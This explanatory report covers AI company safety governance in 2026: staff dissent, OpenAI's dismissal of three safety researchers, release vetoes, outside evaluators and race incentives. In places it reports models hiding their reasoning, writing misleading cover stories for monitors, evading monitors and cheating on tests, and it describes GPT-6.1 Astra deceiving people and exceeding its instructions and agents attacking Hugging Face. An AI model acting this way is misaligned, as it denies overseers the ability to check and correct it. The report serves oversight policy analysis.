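Two senior colleagues then publicly agreed with much of what he had written, without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He said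 researchers could not yet reliably align these systems and had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger and Marks probably know more about alignment than Coxon does, and they still had jobs to lose, so their posts are better evidence than his that Anthropic's specialists consider the danger serious. The posts also count in Anthropic's favour, because its staff evidently felt able to contradict the reassuring version of events under their own names.

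But a belief that AI might kill everyone is hardly inside information. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger, who sees far more capable models, gives a somewhat higher estimate. Although Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, most of what he wrote was dissent.

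Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, did not dispute it either. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and observes that he then published a plan to keep building. The posts had 169 million views by then, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. Coxon had reached the chief executive and a good part of the public, but he and Amodei still disagreed about whether Anthropic should continue.

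### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and had worked on ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

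OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

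A week later the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to The Information, which had run an article about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs by talking to outsiders.

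Each of them gave a different account of the dismissal:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before he shared anything.
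- **Wang** said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

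METR's role is still unclear. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that when speaking to Fortune, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But OpenAI told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That wording could mean that the work with evaluators was part of the problem, or only that critics were wrong to focus on it.

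Nobody outside the dispute knows what information the three shared or with whom, which rules they broke, or whether colleagues had done the same without punishment. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, but the public evidence doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. An employer may have good reasons not to publish details about former staff, such as privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. The three may also have left out facts that hurt their case.

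Still, their letter is useful evidence about OpenAI before October. Korbak and colleagues write that, until the week of the dismissals, staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on outside experts. They describe no warning that managers ignored. They had a reason to be polite, since they hoped to persuade their readers. But their praise is notable because OpenAI had just had them escorted out or locked out of their work, and it suggests that informal dissent had often been safe there.

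In their letter, Korbak and colleagues complained mainly that the rules were unclear. They wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that conduct that seemed normal in September had become grounds for dismissal. Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for firing them, other staff can't learn from those reasons without knowing them.

Suppose METR asks the researcher from the earlier example how often the model evaded its monitor. She can give the summary's figure of 2 in 188 or mention the twelve missing runs. In August she might have just mentioned them. After October she would be wise to ask a lawyer first. SB 53 would not clearly help her, because it protects reports to officials and within the company.

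OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty fairly easily. Korbak and colleagues asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to ensure its models can still be monitored, and to honour Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In the memo, the research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. A page of rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would be a good test of that agreement and would reveal no private details about the three.

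### Dissent by people who stayed

Early in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories wanted their companies to refuse those uses too.

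The signers of the open letter wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if staff did not know where others stood. This is a sensible reason to use an open letter. An employee who objects alone may think she is the only one, and her company may think so too. If she reports confidentially to Compliance, neither learns how many colleagues agree. A company would also find it much harder to dismiss several hundred people than one.

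In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out building technology designed to cause harm. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, so the protest changed the company's policy for about seven years.

Most of the people quoted in the November 24 Axios report are also dissenters who have kept quiet in public. Mills found them divided about what to do with models that many staff think are unsafe to release. Some believe researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, which would make it even harder for outsiders to examine them.

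Her sources gave technical reasons for their worry. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat on them. The most advanced internal models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said of models more intelligent than people, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

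Both companies replied without denying the account. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also mentioned delays to pretraining for a recent model.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees. "Many employees" could mean 50 or 2,000. The sources chose to talk to a journalist, and because Mills does not name them, readers can't tell how many work on safety. The report is still valuable because most public criticism comes from people who have resigned, and these sources include people who haven't.

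Some of them told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and might choose profit over safety. Marks had written in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both claims could be true if executives fear superintelligence in general but hear little about recent test results. An internal channel should fix that kind of reporting failure, but a better channel won't help if executives hear the results and go ahead anyway.

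### Who leaves, who stays and who can afford to talk

We can't conclude from so many departures that the safeguards have failed without knowing how many such departures to expect from a company whose safeguards worked.

A company that handles safety warnings well can have as many publicly reported resignations as one that handles them badly. If a company with 300 safety staff handles every warning well, but one in a hundred leaves each year with a public warning because they oppose building such models at all, newspapers will report three resignations. If the same company handled warnings badly, nine people might want to leave with a public warning, but newspapers would still report only three if contracts and fear of losing shares kept the other six quiet.

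Kokotajlo came closest to giving a real figure when he told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. Losing nearly half of a team so quickly is a bad sign. But this was one former employee's estimate, and it doesn't show how many people left OpenAI's other teams in the same period. Skilled AI researchers can change jobs easily, and they often do so for reasons other than safety.

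A company could settle much of this by publishing yearly departure rates for safety staff and for comparable researchers, along with the reasons they gave for leaving.

Pessimism may not be the only difference between people who leave and those who stay. Some leave for better offers. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit for skilled foreigners, generally has 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job, which is a strong reason to avoid a quarrel. Other safety researchers stay because they are worried, since they may reasonably think that a replacement would object less than they do.

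Coxon's description of Anthropic makes an employee's decision to stay even harder to interpret. Staff who believe that every rival would be more reckless can consider their own company dangerous and still think the world is better off if they help it win. Hubinger and Marks may not reason this way, but their decision to stay is weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards satisfy them.

Moves between companies also make resignations harder to interpret. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021. Leike moved there too, presumably because he thought Anthropic took safety more seriously, though it also competed with the company he had criticised. If the most worried people keep moving from one company to another, the company they leave will have fewer critics and may well see fewer resignations, which would make it look calmer in the press. Coxon's impression that OpenAI's staff had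 not absorbed the stakes is consistent with this, although he gave no figures.

Money can make it easier or harder to speak out. A researcher who has already sold shares worth several million dollars can afford to resign and spend a year criticising her former employer. One whose shares vest next spring has a reason to wait, even if her contract contains no threat, because people who leave normally forfeit unvested shares. People who depend on their wages and have no shares to sell, such as contractors paid by the hour to red-team models, are probably the least able to take the risk, and they hardly appear among the well-known cases.

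Anthropic's stock market listing may change these incentives. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Companies usually stop staff from selling shares for some months after a listing. If more people leave Anthropic with warnings in 2027, some of them may have held the same views for years but been unable to afford to voice them until they could sell their shares.

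These biases run in different directions, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how well a company handles warnings. A person's statement on leaving can be more informative, especially if it includes dates, documents or an event that someone else can confirm. For example, Kokotajlo's claim about the Bing tests is better evidence of a failed safeguard than Coxon's 169 million views.

### Which complaints could a reporting channel settle?

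A complaint about a broken process is that the company did not do what it said it would, or that the people deciding do not know something the complainant knows. Someone independent could investigate and fix the problem. A disagreement about strategy remains even when everyone has the facts and has followed the rules. Some of the main cases involve both.

| Case | What was in dispute | Who or what could have settled it |
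|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | Google's reasons for blocking a paper | A reviewer who gave written reasons, and an appeal |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Bing tests without the safety board's approval | An investigator with the power to stop the tests |
| Leike, 2024 | Too little computing power and attention for safety | An auditor for any promised resources; the company's leaders for its priorities |
| Google and OpenAI staff, 2026 | Military use of AI | The companies' leaders, or a law |
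| Coxon, 2026 | Racing towards superintelligence | An agreement between companies, or a law |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Whether they had broken the rules on sharing information | A neutral reviewer with the evidence and a written policy |

Leike's complaint is the hardest to classify. OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. If the team did not get its share, an internal auditor could have confirmed this from the usage records and told the board. But Leike also thought the company had the wrong priorities, and an auditor cannot prove that a chief executive should care more about safety.

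The same distinction applies to the example of the missing test runs. If the researcher wants the twelve runs restored to the summary, a good channel can get that done within days. But if she believes nobody should train a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, Compliance can only record her opinion and pass it on.

Defenders of voluntary safeguards can fairly say that several of the best-known critics, including Coxon and Adler, were not describing a failure of internal reporting. A company may hear an employee out, answer her honestly and still carry on with its plans. No employer can promise that every researcher will get her way on strategy, and a hotline designed to guarantee this would soon let a few people veto the company's strategy.

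However, this defence concedes that the most serious warnings from staff concern a decision that internal channels were never designed to change. Amodei could learn what Coxon thought without a hotline. Marks's explanation for why companies keep building is commercial pressure and fear of rivals, which would apply just as much to a chief executive who had read every employee's reports.

Better reporting channels may not make public resignations rarer. Companies would settle more complaints about missing data, skipped approvals and unfair treatment before anyone resigned over them. A larger share of the remaining resignations would come from people who, like Coxon, thought the company should not be building its next model at all.

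## Can red teams and outside experts stop a release?

People who test models usually have a narrower complaint than Coxon's. A red-teamer may find that one model helps with a weapon or hides what it is doing, and want the company to fix the fault or hold the model back. She can rarely do either herself, so her finding has to reach someone who can.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out such a route for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. A finding goes through four steps:

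1. Staff test the model, sometimes with outside help, and write up what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

People usually shorten the evidence as they pass it up the company. The researcher in the earlier example has logs of 200 runs, which show that the model evaded its monitor 7% of the time. If her colleague's summary goes to the Safety Advisory Group, its members will read a figure of about 1%. They may give sensible advice based on that figure, and the leadership and the board would then have no reason to look again or to veto the release.

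Something like this may have happened before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The public doesn't know whether the board committee heard about any of this before the attack.

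At other companies, it can be hard to tell who can stop a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and the researchers often could not tell who made the final decision or had a veto. They scored only what the companies had written down, so some may have clearer rules in practice, but a tester who has to find out who can stop a launch during a dispute will probably find out too late.

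### Who can advise and who can refuse

Very few bodies can block a release. A company can ignore a body that may only advise. If the company must hear a body, it has to consider that body's view before deciding, but can still reject it.

| Body | Power over a release | What happens if the company's managers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Expert councils | May advise | They can go ahead |
| Contracted red teams and evaluators | May advise | They can go ahead, and often control what the testers publish |
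| Government testing institutes in Britain and the US | May advise | They can go ahead |
| Internal safety teams, through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Must be heard, under OpenAI's own framework | They can reject the recommendation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No direct vote on a release, but a say in who the directors are | The trustees can choose different directors later |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can refuse | The committee can halt the release |

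Advice can still change a model. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the software that screens out dangerous requests. The institutes' red-teamers found several ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The institutes didn't need a veto because the companies also wanted classifiers that worked. Companies are less likely to follow advice when it means giving up a launch.

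OpenAI has sometimes gone further and answered its advisers in public. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it estimated how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks, and OpenAI changed it in response. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Requiring companies to do this every time would put little burden on them. It would also have helped the researcher with the twelve missing runs, because her colleague would have had to justify leaving them out.

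Internal safety teams are closest to the evidence, but they work for the people they may need to contradict. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, managers who can reorganise a safety team have some influence over how strongly it objects. A senior risk officer could give such a team more influence, but Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had documented anything like this role in detail.

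Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of the company's directors. This gives the trustees a lot of long-term influence over the company but very little over a particular release. If they learned that Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model within days, they could warn the directors and perhaps replace some of them later, but they could not vote on the release. Directors who know they could be replaced may take the warning more seriously.

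### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a release, and much of that power comes from agreements with state officials. In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Under these agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

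In theory, this removes much of the conflict of interest that advocates of binding rules complain about. It is also less voluntary than most of OpenAI's other safeguards, because the attorneys general could presumably go to court if the company ignored the committee.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence that someone other than the managers can delay a release than any policy document is. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it's hard to tell whether it stopped something dangerous or only asked for more paperwork.

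Not For Private Gain has several doubts about the committee. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. When the group published its report in September 2026, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second foundation-only director by late October, and Christiano's appointment that September may have met that requirement. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation, even though the foundation can halt the company's releases.

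OpenAI also has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If managers cut a test from three weeks to one to meet a launch date and class this as a scheduling decision, the committee may never consider it.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra never came out

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond its instructions without checking back. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

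OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public case for leaving the decision to the company. Before any customer used the model, OpenAI's own tests found that it exceeded its instructions and deceived people, and the company gave up the launch. The fault also affected something OpenAI wanted to sell. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the new model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. Customers can hardly leave a model to work alone if it behaves this way.

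OpenAI made the decision, and Ray's report does not mention any outside body taking part. It is unclear whether Jain, Altman or the board committee made the final call. The committee could have forced the decision if the managers had wanted to go ahead. No outside evaluator could have done so, and the federal government had only asked companies for time to assess their models. California could perhaps have fined OpenAI afterwards if the release had broken the framework the company files under SB 53.

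The 2025 Preparedness Framework lists deception as one way a model might undermine its safeguards, but sets no measurable limit on it. The people who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra therefore seem to have relied on judgement. They may well have been right, but outsiders don't know where "the bar" was and can't check whether OpenAI holds its next model to the same one.

Circumstances also made caution easier than usual. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. The Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier, and another misbehaving model would have been very hard to defend. The public might never have heard about the decision, since OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

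OpenAI has since described a more regular process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first keep the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from other systems. Staff then use it inside the company under close monitoring, and finally the company releases it to the public. The model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. This is an improvement on a single check before launch, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time.

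Reviewers can point to specific errors more easily in a written argument that a model is safe than in a general impression that it is. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, although OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star". However, OpenAI still runs the reviews and can change the process, just as it can end a training pause that it chose to begin.

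### Advice that came without a veto

OpenAI has set up several groups of outside advisers. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security specialists, which *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) describes as an advisory group. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI helps guide the company's work on users' mental health.

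Members of the well-being council objected to OpenAI's plans to allow adult content in ChatGPT. The objection fell within the subject on which OpenAI had asked for their help, but the company's published description of the council does not require it to follow the advice or explain why it hasn't, so any decision to delay or drop such a feature is voluntary. Adult content is far from a catastrophic risk, but a council that advises on cyberattacks could be in the same position.

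A short deadline can weaken a tester as much as a lack of formal power. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Outside evaluators had even less chance to affect the launch. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo Research did their assessments after OpenAI had released the text version. Their findings could still influence later features but could not delay a model that people were already using.

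Access had improved by the following year. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. But METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models would have performed better with more effort from its testers, so its results may have understated what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

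Short tests are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitor once in every 500 runs. A tester with time for 200 runs has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing this, compared with about 2% for a tester with time for 2,000 runs. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 may have been enough for its questions, but a company that sets the length of a test also affects what the test is likely to find.

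METR concluded from the o3 tests that testing a model's abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". More days of testing would not have solved the whole problem, since a model can be dangerous while only staff are using it.

### The terms of outside testing

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The terms of the agreement and anything they learn from a model that is not yet public are confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. But the extracts set no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. A tester who shares a finding without approval risks a legal dispute, and how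 far the law protects contractors is a separate question.

The contracts' payment terms are better. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in cash or in free use of its models, and the payment never depends on the result. Some testers, including METR, decline it. A tester who accepts may still worry about getting the next contract, especially if only a few companies build models worth testing. A nonprofit that refuses payment avoids that worry but still needs the company's permission to test again.

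In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods people use to control them, and studying whether training encourages this. OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the limits of their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

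Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the main conditions:

- **Access:** Staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
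- **People:** OpenAI must approve each member of the team.
- **Money:** Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace.
- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report. OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.
- **Disputes:** Transluce can take a disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

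These terms are better for outsiders than the 2025 contracts in some important ways. A refusal by OpenAI will leave a public record, and the findings will go to people who can halt a release. The older contracts gave testers no assurance that a director would read their reports.

The pilot still falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it much more restrictive, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought people should be glad of a credible voluntary programme, but said it did not meet Altman's commitment. Both points are fair for a pilot that began two months after the promise. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

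The most serious restriction prevents assessors from publishing findings about internal-only models. If Transluce had examined GPT-6.1 Astra in September under these terms, it could not have published anything it found, because OpenAI never released the model. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in keeping unfinished products secret, and early publication could help someone exploit a flaw. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice in computer security. But the public has no other way to examine these models, so publishing a summary after a fixed delay would be a better compromise than publishing nothing.

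Outside reviewers sometimes publish unwelcome results. In October 2026, METR published a review that had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. But publication delays a release only if the company has to wait for it before launching. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, not before each launch. Transluce's terms do not require OpenAI to delay a model until the committee has read its findings.

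In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and announced its support for two California bills on independent testing: SB 813, which covers the infrastructure for safety assessments, and AB 1405, which covers standards for AI auditors. Common standards would make it harder for a company to dismiss a finding by questioning the tester's competence. But in its June blueprint, OpenAI opposed letting government evaluators block a release, and it has not offered that power to the outside testers it invites.

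## Do companies keep their promises when competitors press ahead?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to hold back a model if they cannot make it safe enough. Keeping that promise puts a company at little disadvantage while its competitors are also waiting, but at a much greater one when a competitor is about to launch.

### A race between two companies

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B each choose whether to be careful or to race. A careful company resolves serious warnings before it releases a model, while a racing company releases the model without resolving them. Each outcome has a score for each company, with higher scores being better, that counts both its profits and its share of the danger. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and the danger is greater. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful company gets 1.

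Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between racing and being careful. If B is careful, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get by both being careful. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or ignorant of the danger. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in July 2026.

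Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any company that races. A company that races alone gets 2 points instead of 4, and if both race, each gets 0 instead of 2. Being careful then earns a company one point more than racing, whatever the other does, so both are careful and neither pays the penalty.

If B is in another country and the law cannot reach it, A still does best by being careful, but B does best by racing. A then gets 1 and B gets 4. This leaves A worse off than with no law, so A has a good reason to lobby against the penalty.

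| What they do (A's score, then B's) | No penalty | Penalty for both | Penalty for A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A races | 4, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Only B races | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

A penalty deters a company from racing only if it is larger than the gain, which is one point here. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the $2 billion cost of delay in the earlier warning example. The company must also expect the regulator to find out. If the regulator catches only one racing company in three, a penalty of two points averages about 0.67, which is less than the gain from racing. Outsiders rarely see a company ignore a warning, so the regulator would depend partly on insiders such as the researcher with the twelve missing test runs.

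The example leaves out some reasons for hope. Real companies compete repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's care by being careful too. Being careful may also benefit a company directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy those practices. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If a reputation for care were worth more than one point, both companies in the example would be careful without any law.

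### How earlier promises fared

In 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their weights.

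Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, so a company with good security could still score zero if it hadn't disclosed it. Companies have reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but a promise that nobody can check does little to stop a company from dropping it when tempted. The scores also don't show whether competition caused the poor results, since some companies may have been disorganised.

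Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. In a December 2025 evaluation of these frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the twelve would have scored 54%.

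The wording on pauses was especially weak. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as important as halting development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its promise. None of the twelve scored 25% or higher for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

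Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions, without clear justification. Companies should revise these documents as they learn, and a new version may drop a test because it proved useless. But unless companies list their changes and explain them, outsiders can't easily tell such an improvement from a weakened commitment.

### Promises with an exception for rivals

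Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have both changed in what they say about pausing and about competitors.

| Policy | When the company holds back | What changes if a competitor goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It pauses training if its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | It may loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
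| Anthropic, 2024 | It holds back a model, or pauses training, until the required safeguards are ready | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without similar ones, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 (version 3) | It delays until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | The duty to delay ends once it has used up its lead |
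| OpenAI, 2023 | It releases only models with "medium" risk or less after safeguards, and stops developing those above "high" | No exception |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It needs safeguards before releasing a "High" model, and halts development at "Critical" until it has defined adequate ones | It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor |

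The description of version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong that quotes phrases from the policy's Appendix A. Fiction is a poor source for a contract-like policy, but the account is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's complaint that Anthropic walked back its commitments on pausing in version 3.0.

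Anthropic and OpenAI both gave themselves more room to respond to competitors. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in something close to a global emergency, while its second allowed one for an ordinary competitor with poor safeguards. OpenAI added its exception in 2025.

A conditional promise can be sincere. In the two-company example, a company that stays careful while its rival races gets the worst score and does not prevent the danger. OpenAI's exception also has sensible limits, because the company must announce when it uses the exception and confirm that the change will not add much to the overall risk.

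However, the company that wants the exception also judges whether its rival's conduct justifies it. It usually can't see the rival's internal safeguards, so it may have to guess. If every company has such a clause, one company's lapse can release all the others from their promises, and each can correctly say it was not the first. Stelling and colleagues similarly warned that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time".

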